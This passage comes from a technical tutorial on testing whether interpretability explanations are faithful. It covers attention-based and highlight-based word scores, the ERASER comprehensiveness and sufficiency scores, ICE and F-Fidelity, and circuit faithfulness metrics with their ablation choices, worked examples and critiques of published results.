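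Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, including sentiment analysis and questions about images. Most methods often got the sign wrong. Those that produce only positive weights did worst, and raw attention was the worst of these. Multiplying attention by its gradient helped a great deal, and the worked example shows why. The gradient of the head's contribution with respect to a weight $a_j$ is the value effect $u_j$, so the product $a_j u_j$ is exactly the token's contribution, with the correct sign. The products in the example are 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10. In a deep network, the product only approximates the contribution.

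The test checks only the top item, and any change in the wrong direction counts as a failure, however small. The result also depends on how the experimenter removes the item. In the worked example, token 1 passes if the experimenter only sets its weight to 0, but fails if the experimenter also renormalises the other weights. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an item, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them but can hide disagreement between them.

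Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would copy from that position, so a large weight on a tiny vector counts for little. If we use the sizes of the value effects in the worked example as a stand-in for length, the three tokens score 0.07, 0.40 and 0.10, which correctly ranks token 2 first. But length has no sign, so token 3 appears to support the answer it counts against. That is why this method was also among the worst in Liu and colleagues' test. A long vector may also point in a direction that makes no difference to the answer.

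Weighting by length is more useful for spotting heads that put their attention on tokens they copy little from. Because softmax makes the weights add up to 1, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no position holds anything useful to it. Many heads put most of it on the first token of the text, a separator or a full stop, which researchers call an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya found one by accident. In their models, average attention falls steeply with distance, but in Llama 3.2 1B it jumped at exactly 100 tokens to 3.7 times its level at five tokens, because their sampling had reached the start of the text. They left that distance out of their analysis. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT often gives large weights to its separator tokens but copies very short vectors from them, so these tokens contribute much less than they appear to in a heat map.

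Renormalising is especially misleading for such heads. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token but copies almost nothing from it. If an experimenter deletes that weight and renormalises, the other weights become 20 times as large. The output may then change a lot, which would make the first token seem like the most important one in the text. Deleting the weight without renormalising would show that the head had copied almost nothing from the first token.

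## Testing highlighted input words by removing or keeping them

A highlight marks input words and doesn't describe the model's internals, so an experimenter can test it by editing the text alone. They can delete the highlighted words and measure how far the model's confidence falls, or delete everything else and measure how much confidence remains. Both tests are easy to run, but the edited text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and two reasonable ways of editing the text can lead to opposite conclusions.

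### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these experiments into two standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Its scores for faithfulness don't use those human marks directly:

$$
\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)
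$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $r$ is the highlighted words alone, $x \setminus r$ is the text without them, and $p$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. Suppose the sentiment model gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without "acting" and "superb" the probability is 0.60, and with only those two words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$, and sufficiency is $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$. Both scores measure a drop in probability, so a good highlight has high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency.

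A highlight that marked the whole text would have a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so only highlights of equal size can be compared fairly. Many methods score every word but don't set how many to highlight. For these, DeYoung and colleagues mark as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in the same dataset, or they average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The table shows these averaged results for two of the datasets. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

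| Source of the highlight | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

All three methods beat a random order on film reviews, but on e-SNLI, keeping the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words. This may be partly because e-SNLI inputs average 16 tokens, so the top 1% or 5% is one word at most, and few models could compare two sentences from one word.

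LIME's lead is less impressive than it looks, because LIME computes its word scores from the same kind of experiment used to test them. It runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions a more extreme case, a measure that checks whether the word scores add up to the change in the model's output. Methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

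### Duplicate evidence and words that work together

Both scores are misleading when words don't contribute independently. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive when the review contains enough evidence, and 0.5 otherwise. In one review, either "superb" or "moving" is enough on its own. In another, the evidence is the phrase "must see", and both words are needed.

| Review | Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
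|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | "superb" | 0 | 0 |
| Either word is enough | "superb", "moving" | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both words are needed | "must" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both words are needed | "must", "see" | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first review, a highlight of "superb" gets a comprehensiveness score of zero, although the model uses that word. It gets the best possible sufficiency score, even though it leaves out "moving". In the second review, highlighting half the phrase gets the same comprehensiveness score as highlighting all of it, and highlighting only one word gets the worst possible sufficiency score, even though the model needs that word.

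Negation can make a complete highlight score lower than an incomplete one. Suppose a model gives the positive label a probability of 0.8 when a text contains "not bad", 0.1 when it contains only "bad", and 0.5 when it contains neither word. Marking only "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7, because removing it leaves "bad" behind. Marking both words gives 0.3. For a short highlight, the experimenter can find such cases by removing every combination of the marked words, of which there are 31 for five words.

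Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example with four features in which the two scores rank two highlights in opposite orders. With the scores rescaled to probabilities, the model gives the full input a probability of 1. A highlight of features 3 and 4 gets 0.95 for comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and 0.70 for sufficiency, where lower is better. A highlight of features 2 and 3 gets 0.75 and 0.65. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the probability by 0.60, far more than removing any other single feature, yet a highlight of features 1 and 2 is the worst of the three on both scores.

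Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither score is the correct measure of faithfulness. Before choosing a score, anyone who uses a highlight has to decide whether they are claiming that the highlighted words are necessary or sufficient for the prediction. This seems right, and it makes averaging the two scores a poor idea, because an average would hide that "superb" in the first review is sufficient but not necessary.

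### Text unlike the training data

Deleting words can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to their importance. Without its highlighted words, "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" becomes "The plot is thin, but the is", which is unlike a normal review. If the model's confidence falls, it may be because the evidence is gone or because the model handles broken sentences badly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) observes that earlier evaluations typically deleted words or replaced them with fixed values, and argues for comparison texts that resemble the training data.

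*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of the problem by removing parts of the input at random. Blanking out 10% of the image cut an image classifier's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%. A copy of the classifier, trained further on images with random gaps, still got 73.0% right with the same share missing, so nearly all of the fall came from the unfamiliar gaps rather than the lost information.

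Small text classifiers lost less accuracy. With 10% of the words blanked out, an LSTM's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews fell from 82.5% to 79.8%, and a small transformer's fell from 80.9% to 73.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that simpler tests are adequate for many text models. But a sufficiency test with 20% of the words highlighted removes the other 80%, and this experiment doesn't show how well a model performs with that many words missing.

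### What each remedy assumes and costs

| Remedy | Procedure | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Put a special blank token in place of each removed word | The model treats the blank as missing text | Almost nothing |
| Infilling | Put other text in place of the removed words | The new text favours no answer | A supply of suitable text, and several draws from it |
| Retraining after removal | Remove the highlighted words from the dataset and train a new model on what is left | The new model uses the same words as the old one, and the gaps give nothing away | A training run for every explanation method and every share of words |
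| Fine-tuning on altered inputs | Train a copy of the model further on inputs with random gaps, then test the copy | The copy still works as the original does | One extra training run per model and dataset, and access to the weights |

Masking suits models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in blanks. It suits most current chat models less well, because they were trained to predict the next word in text without blanks. Infilling puts new words in place of the removed ones, which keeps the text at its normal length. However, the resulting mix of unrelated fragments is also unnatural, and the new words may support a different answer. The experiment then tests whether the highlighted words can outweigh the new ones, which is a stronger claim than that the highlighted words are sufficient on their own.

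Retraining after removal is usually called ROAR, for "RemOve And Retrain". The gaps left by the removed words can reveal the correct label. Suppose an explanation method tends to mark the last word of positive reviews and the first word of negative ones. A new model could learn to classify reviews by the position of the gap, and accuracy would stay high even if the method had removed all the useful words. A deeper problem is that ROAR tests the dataset more than the original model. If the original model relied on "superb" and ignored "moving", a new model trained without "superb" could learn to use "moving" and do just as well. The result would wrongly suggest that "superb" hadn't mattered to the original model.

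Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random gaps. This avoids the leak because the gaps don't depend on any explanation, and it means a single copy can test many explanation methods. By default, the fine-tuning removes up to 10% of the input. The test then removes a random half of the highlighted parts, or fewer if half would exceed the same 10% limit, and averages over 50 draws. F-Fidelity's version of the sufficiency test also removes at most 10% of the input, but from the parts that aren't highlighted. It never gives the model the highlighted words alone, so passing it doesn't establish that those words are enough.

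The copy is also a different model from the original. Zheng and colleagues find that fine-tuning with larger gaps makes the copy more robust but lowers its agreement with the original's predictions. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models compute their answers in the same way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the copy by counting word scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions that the model itself met in training. This definition is a sensible goal for new models, but it excludes most existing ones.

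### ICE: comparing highlights with random words

Besides changing the removal method, researchers can address the problem of odd text by comparing each highlight with random words removed in the same way. In *ICE*, a March 2026 preprint, Basu and Chakraborty did this for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 texts from each of four English datasets. They highlighted either the 20% of tokens with the highest attention, averaged over all heads and layers, or the 20% with the largest gradients. For each text, they also drew 50 random sets of the same size.

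They then removed everything outside the highlight, either by deletion or by infilling with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that would reveal an answer. Their score is the share of the model's original signal that remains:

$$
\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}
$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on the full text, $s(r)$ the score when only the highlighted words remain, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score on an empty text. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The highlight therefore keeps (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22 / 0.28, or 79% of the signal.

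Suppose this highlight beats 46 of the 50 random sets. Basu and Chakraborty call the resulting win rate of 92% strong faithfulness. But four random sets did at least as well, so the p-value is

$$
p = \frac{4 + 1}{50 + 1} = \frac{5}{51} \approx 0.10
$$

About one random pair in ten would do as well as the highlighted pair, which is weak evidence from a single text. Drawing more random pairs wouldn't help much, because five words make only ten pairs, or 21 if the commas count as tokens. Even an exact comparison with all of them could not give a p-value below 1/10 or 1/21. For short texts, the evidence has to come from many texts. An average win rate of 92% over 500 reviews would be strong evidence.

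The table gives the average win rates for attention highlights, first under deletion and then under infilling. A highlight no better than random words would score about 50%, or slightly less because ties count as losses.

| Model | Film reviews, one sentence | Film reviews, long | Inference (e-SNLI) | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
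| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | **86.4 / 42.6** | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

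For Llama 3.2 on inference, attention highlights beat random words 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under infilling. The new text may create a contradiction between the two sentences, but that can't fully explain the drop, since Qwen's result on the same task hardly changed. Gradient highlights for Llama 3.2 scored 83.7% under deletion and 83.4% under infilling, so they are the safer choice for this model and task.

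Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on how the experimenter removes the text. The 44-point gap shows that it can, but that gap is an outlier. Across the three datasets with short texts, the median difference between the two methods is 1.7 points. Only three of the 28 pairs in the table have one result above 50% and the other below, and one of those pairs differs by just 0.9 points (50.3% and 49.4%). On long reviews, infilling gave the higher figure for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review does more damage than replacing it.

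They also report that 18 of 56 English settings fell below 50% under deletion (4 with attention and 14 with gradients), and they call these highlights "anti-faithful". That term overstates the result, because about 28 of the 56 would fall below 50% if every highlight were random. Nine of the 18 are within five points of 50%, and the 95% intervals published for other settings extend up to 5.5 points either side. The clearest failures are further below 50%, such as the 29.5% for gradient highlights with GPT-2 on inference. ERASER's comparison with random orderings could also have revealed such failures, although Basu and Chakraborty say that the benchmark has no random baselines.

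Another limit is that the method tests only whether the highlighted words are enough for the model's prediction, not whether the model needs them. Comparing with random sets of words cancels the effect of odd text only if that effect is the same for every set, which it isn't. On a sample of 100 short reviews, GPT-2's attention highlights had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted and 12.9% when they were replaced with blank tokens.

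The wording of the prompt also affects the results. GPT-2's gradient highlights beat random words 14.7% of the time with one wording of the inference question and 68.6% with another. With either wording, the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, as it would by guessing among three answers. When a model barely responds to the text, highlighted words can have little more effect on its answer than random ones.

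Results outside English vary even more. Attention highlights scored 82.7% for Qwen in German and 15.8% for GPT-2 in French under deletion. The French figure needs checking because no result was below 49% in a separate experiment that included GPT-2 and French at the same 20% share. Basu and Chakraborty don't explain the difference.

### Testing the measures themselves

A measure of faithfulness should rank a true explanation above a false one, and checking this requires cases where the experimenter knows which is which. Zheng and colleagues created an artificial ranking by mixing increasing amounts of noise, from none to 100%, into the scores from an established explanation method. More noise should make the explanation worse, so a sound measure should rank the versions from least to most noisy.

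On images explained with GradCAM, plain removal of the highlighted pixels ranked the versions almost backwards. It scored −0.81 on a scale from 1 for the correct order to −1 for its reverse. Removal with retraining (ROAR) scored −0.99, and F-Fidelity scored 0.60. When the experimenters removed the unmarked pixels instead, all of these measures got the order right. On text, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity. These results are good evidence against relying on plain removal or ROAR for images. Plain removal's success on text is weaker evidence in its favor, because telling a signal from noise is easier than choosing between two explanations that both look sensible.

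Basu and Chakraborty tried to validate ICE on cases with a known outcome. In four short reviews, the gradient method had highlighted a word such as "a" instead of the adjectives, and both removal methods gave a win rate of 0%. They count this as correct, but their only reason is that a person wouldn't base a verdict on "a", and a model might. Their positive cases are settings where both removal methods gave high scores, so using them to validate ICE assumes that its scores are right.

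*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) comes closer to a real test. It edits the model so that the experimenter has independent evidence of which of two explanations is more faithful, then counts how often a measure scores that one higher. For example, if a model outputs that Rihanna isn't a researcher because it has stored the fact that she is a singer, a good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that cites this fact. According to Basu and Chakraborty's summary, the study found that no single measure works across all tasks. The study applies this approach to explanations written in words, so its results may not carry over to highlights.

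An experimenter can run a similar check on highlights by training a model to rely on a known word. For example, one could add a meaningless word to half of the training reviews, label those reviews positive regardless of their content, and train a model on the full set. If adding the word to new negative reviews then reliably turns the prediction positive, the experimenter knows at least one word that a faithful highlight must contain. Any measure that rates highlights without that word as more faithful has failed on that model. Passing is weaker evidence that a measure works, because natural text rarely contains a single decisive word.

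### Choosing the share, the removal method and the control

1. Decide whether the highlight claims necessity, sufficiency or both. If it claims both, run both tests and report them separately.
2. Fix the share of words in advance, and show the results for several others. This can decide which method wins. On German reviews, Basu and Chakraborty found that GPT-2's gradient highlights beat its attention highlights by 54.5% to 47.2% when they marked 10% of tokens, and lost by 42.0% to 66.6% when they marked half. If an explanation already marks specific words, test exactly those. The length of human highlights is a convenient default but has no special connection to the model.
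3. Remove the same share of words at random and check the model's accuracy. If it collapses, choose another removal method, because this one can't distinguish important words from unimportant ones. Use at least two methods that alter the text in different ways.
4. Let the purpose of the explanation guide the replacement where it can. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo that replaces a refused applicant's details with those of an approved one. That fits a notice meant to explain why the applicant was refused when others were approved.
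5. Add a harder control than random words. Many words in a random set will be "the", "of" and the like, so beating it may only show that the method prefers nouns and adjectives. Random content words, or the top words from a rival method, give a fairer contest. If the highlight consists of neighbouring words, the random sets should too, since phrases survive deletion better than scattered words.
6. Pool the results over many texts, and give an interval and the size of the effect as well as the win rate.

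When removal methods disagree, the report should give each result. Averaging Llama 3.2's two win rates on inference would give 64.5%, which looks like modest success and describes neither experiment. A better report would read:

> "We compared keeping the 20% of tokens with the most attention to keeping random tokens. The high-attention tokens preserved the model's answer better in 86.4% of comparisons when we deleted the rest of the text, and in 42.6% when we replaced the rest with other text. We cannot tell whether deletion biased the comparison towards these tokens or replacement biased it against them, so we do not claim that they are enough to support the answer. We did not test whether the model needs them."

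Disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency calls for different wording, because it may be a finding about the model:

> "Keeping only the highlighted words preserved the prediction, but removing them hardly changed it. They are sufficient but not necessary, probably because other words in the text carry the same evidence."

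## Testing claims about internal circuits and features

Experimenters can test an explanation that highlights words in the input by editing the text, but a circuit is a claim about the model's internal computation, so they have to change that computation to test it. The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Name the circuit by listing its components and connections and the behaviour they are supposed to produce.
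2. Run the model on a set of prompts. Everywhere outside the circuit, substitute a replacement value for the one the model has just computed. The parts inside the circuit compute as usual from whatever reaches them.
3. Compare the output with that of the intact model.

Circuit researchers call a circuit faithful if its outputs match the full model's. This is narrower than the general sense of the word, because a circuit can reproduce a model's outputs without computing them the way the intact model does.

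### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m$ be the logit difference averaged over all the prompts. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, $M \setminus C$ is the model with only the circuit replaced, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores:

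$$
\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad
\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}
$$

Suppose the intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. This result depends heavily on the baseline. If the fully ablated model had scored 3.0, the same circuit's faithfulness would be only 0.3, because the model would have reached most of the 3.3 without the circuit.

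A lower completeness score is better, and a perfect circuit scores 0. If the model still scores 1.2 with the circuit replaced, completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. The rest of the model can still produce a fifth of the behaviour, so the circuit is probably missing something.

A circuit that included the whole model would pass both tests, so researchers also ask whether it is minimal. One way to measure this is to remove each part $v$ from the circuit in turn:

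$$
\text{minimality}(v) = \frac{m(C) - m(C \setminus v)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}
$$

If removing one head lowers the circuit's score from 3.3 to 3.2, that head contributes 0.1 / 3.5, or about 0.03, and could probably be left out. The formula understates the contribution of parts that back each other up, since removing either one doesn't lower the score as long as the other stays. A fairer test removes the suspected backups before removing the part being tested.

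The size of a circuit also depends on its units. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete. The circuits were about 100 times larger when the units were the numbers that a feed-forward network outputs to the residual stream, instead of the activations inside the network.

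Averaging can hide errors in these scores. Suppose the model scores 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit scores 2 on one and 6 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1, although it is wrong by 2 on both prompts. Measuring the size of the error on each prompt before averaging avoids this problem. Here the average error is 2, more than half of the 3.5-point gap between the intact and ablated models. The KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output distributions also works, because it is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel.

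A circuit's score is also better evidence when it comes from prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. Arora and colleagues picked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and scored them on 40 others. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) looked for a circuit behind a single prediction. A small model trained on children's stories completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". They added neurons until the circuit gave "eat" at least 95% of the probability the original model gave it, which took 11 neurons. Replacing those 11 neurons with zeros cut the probability to about a fifth of its original value. Reaching 95% doesn't test the circuit, because the search continued until it reached that threshold. The drop to a fifth is somewhat better evidence, though it concerns the same prompt.

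### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the model case for this kind of work. It explains how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name in sentences like the one about Mary and John at the shop, a task called indirect object identification. According to this account, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". A last group attends to the remaining name and copies it. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including backup heads that take over when an experimenter removes the main copying heads, and heads that make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves out the heads that work against the right answer can do better than the whole model and get a faithfulness above 1.

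The circuit reproduces the behaviour well on sentences like those used to find it. In a recent test with 100 new prompts, all with the names in the same order, it gave the same answer as the intact model 99% of the time. It is less reliable on other inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. It also cites a 2026 study in which circuits found separately for each prompt fell into several families, so "the" indirect-object circuit may be an average over several circuits.

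### What to put in place of the rest of the model

The experimenter has to replace the removed components with something. Suppose a component outside the circuit has the value 5 when the sentence's subject is singular and 7 when it is plural.

| Replacement | Value used | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Later parts may rely on receiving about 6 from this component on every prompt |
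| Mean | 6 | The model may never meet this value in normal use |
| Resampled, from another prompt | 5 or 7 | The value is realistic, but it may contradict the sentence and support a wrong answer |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness scores depend on choices such as the value that replaces an ablated activation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that switching this value can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits, and that scores from different papers aren't comparable because each research group builds its own choice into its software. Their toolkit therefore reports six diagnostics instead of one score.

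Makou and colleagues found that the result can depend even more on which connections the evaluation keeps. Suppose a circuit includes one connection from head A to head B, but head A also sends its output to twenty other places. Lenient evaluations keep all 21 connections because head A belongs to the circuit, while stricter ones keep only the connection to head B. In their experiments, lenient evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a circuit passes only the lenient test, its components are enough to produce the behavior, but the connections it specifies may still be wrong.

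### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If the choice of replacement shifted every circuit's score by the same amount, it would not change the order of the circuits. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested the order directly in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and measured how often the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better faithfulness score, which they call misranking.

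Four of the tasks had published circuits in pretrained models: predicting indirect objects, Python documentation, acronyms, and a later year to complete a range of years (Greater-Than). Ten more came from InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to carry out known computations. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The measure of behaviour was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the intact model's or, for Greater-Than, the share of valid years.

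The first experiment used circuits made by replacing parts of each published circuit with random parts from outside it, from a single part up to 75% of them. The second compared circuits found by four automatic methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows how often the score favoured the worse circuit on the four tasks with pretrained models.

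| Pairs of circuits | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited: indirect objects | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited: Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited: Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited: acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

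With zero replacement on Greater-Than, choosing by faithfulness was no better than chance, and the wrong choices gave on average 25.5 percentage points fewer valid years. Changing the formula for the score didn't help. Across the discovery methods, the misranking rate under resampling was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit differences and 17.6% with probability differences.

The figures for discovery methods under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4%, overstate the problem. The worse circuit in these pairs fell short by only 0.9 to 2.0 points on average, and with 100 test prompts, each prompt is worth one point. Geng and colleagues counted any difference, however small, so many of these pairs may be ties that were misordered by chance. The edited circuits allow a stricter count. Of the 50,535 pairs on the four tasks, the circuit with the better score was worse by at least 5 points in 0.7% under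 resampling, 5.9% under mean replacement and 21.0% under zero replacement. Many of these pairs are easy comparisons between a lightly edited circuit and a badly damaged one, but the gap between the three methods is large.

Part of that gap arises because the yardstick also uses resampling. To see a circuit's answers, the experimenters have to run it on its own, and they chose to do this by replacing values in the rest of the model with values from other prompts. A faithfulness score that does the same is therefore more likely to agree with the yardstick. A circuit can also match the model's answers without being its mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

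The InterpBench models avoid this difficulty because their true circuits are known. On one of them, zero replacement ranked a damaged circuit above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, and the higher-ranked circuits matched answers 61 points less often on average. With resampling, this happened in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any of the ten models, and the average drop in matched answers was always below 0.4 points. This is the study's best evidence that zero replacement can be seriously misleading and that resampling is the safer default.

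Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit take some of their input from parts outside it, so a circuit can rank higher because the replacement values disrupt it less. To test this, they picked 100 pairs in which the worse circuit was at least half a point behind and the score misranked the two on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied to both circuits and changed nothing else. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of connections was enough.

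This shows that a few outside signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, which is a good reason not to choose between circuits on a small difference in faithfulness. It's weaker evidence that restoring the signals corrects an error, because the search tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. If restoring signals changed the rankings regardless of which circuit was better, that many attempts would often produce a reversal, and some reversals would carry over to new prompts. Running the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs would settle this. If it reversed nearly all of those too, the 96 reversals would be little evidence of which circuit is better.

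### Random circuits as controls

A faithfulness score of 0.8 means little until we know what random circuits of the same size would score. Suppose a circuit has 40 of a model's 144 heads. The experimenter draws 99 random sets of 40 heads, with the same number from each layer as the circuit, and scores them the same way. If none of them reaches 0.8, the p-value is 1/100.

For circuits made of individual connections, random circuits are too easy to beat. Connections picked at random seldom form a path from the input to the output, so most random circuits do nothing. A harder control keeps most of the proposed circuit and replaces some of its connections with random ones, as in the edited circuits of Geng and colleagues. On the indirect object task, replacing 5% of the published circuit's connections lowered agreement with the model from 99% to 95%, replacing 20% lowered it to 66%, and replacing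 75% lowered it to 48%. So the published choice of connections matters, and a rival circuit that scored 95% would do no better than the published one with 5% of its connections replaced at random.

A circuit can beat random circuits and still not be good. Under resampling, the published circuit for Python documentation gave the model's answer on 34% of prompts, compared with 11% after three quarters of its connections were swapped. It clearly captures something, but it still gets most answers wrong. Circuits from three of the four discovery methods did slightly better on average, so researchers shouldn't treat the published circuit as the correct answer that discovery methods have to recover.

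### Interchange interventions, and variables that a model holds but doesn't use

Faithfulness scores test which parts matter, but not what those parts compute. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately summarizes a complicated system, provides a stricter test for claims about what they compute. This test, the interchange intervention, is a form of patching in which the algorithm predicts the result.

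Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task that shows how this works. They trained small transformers to find a digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 on the right, and the answer is

$$
y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B
$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15. The formula suggests an algorithm that divides $N$ by $B^D$, rounds down, then divides the result by $B$ and keeps the remainder. To test whether a model uses this algorithm, an experimenter would follow these steps.

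1. State where in the model the quotient is supposed to be, for instance in the residual stream at a certain token position and layer.
2. Choose two inputs. For 255 in base 16 and position 1, the quotient is 15 and the answer is 15. For 100 in base 10 and position 1, the quotient is 10 and the answer is 0.
3. Work out what the algorithm would do on the first input with the second input's quotient. The remainder of 10 divided by 16 is 10, so it would answer 10.
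4. Copy the internal value from the model's run on the second input into its run on the first, and see whether the model also answers 10.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and report how often the model and the algorithm agree.

The pair is a good choice because neither input produces 10 on its own. If the model still output 15 after the patch, the patched value would not be the quotient it uses. If it output 0, the patch would also have carried over the final answer or the other base.

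Darade and Thorat first checked whether the residual stream at the token for $D$ contained the quotient. They fitted simple linear models, or probes, to predict the quotient from it, and the predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ = 0.96, where 1 is perfect). Predicting the quotient from the input numbers alone gave only 0.50. From these results, a researcher could easily conclude that the model computes the quotient at this token and passes it on to where it writes the answer.

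To test whether the quotient reached the answer positions through that token, they replaced what those positions read from the token with values from a run on a different input. If it did, changing $N$, $B$ or $D$ in the other input should change the answer in the patched run.

| What differed in the other input | Model kept its own answer | Model gave the other input's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number $N$ | 100% | |
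| Only the base $B$ | 100% | |
| Only the digit position $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions used only the digit position from this token, not the quotient, although the probe could decode the quotient there. In another control, the same kind of probe could decode much of the quotient from copies of the networks with random weights. A transformer that mixes $N$, $B$ and $D$ at one position makes many functions of them easy to decode, whether or not later computation uses them, which helps explain why the quotient was readable.

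The result covers one route in a small model, and the quotient could still play a part elsewhere. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a circuit and found one that kept about a fifth of the attention links and still answered 93.4% of questions correctly. In it, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travelled mostly separately and met only where the model writes the answer. That makes it unlikely that the model computes the quotient earlier, though finding a circuit that is enough for most answers doesn't rule out another way of producing them.

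### Causal scrubbing, and why one study used averages instead

An interchange intervention usually tests one variable at a time. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once by making every replacement that the explanation says is harmless. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, divide it into two conditions:

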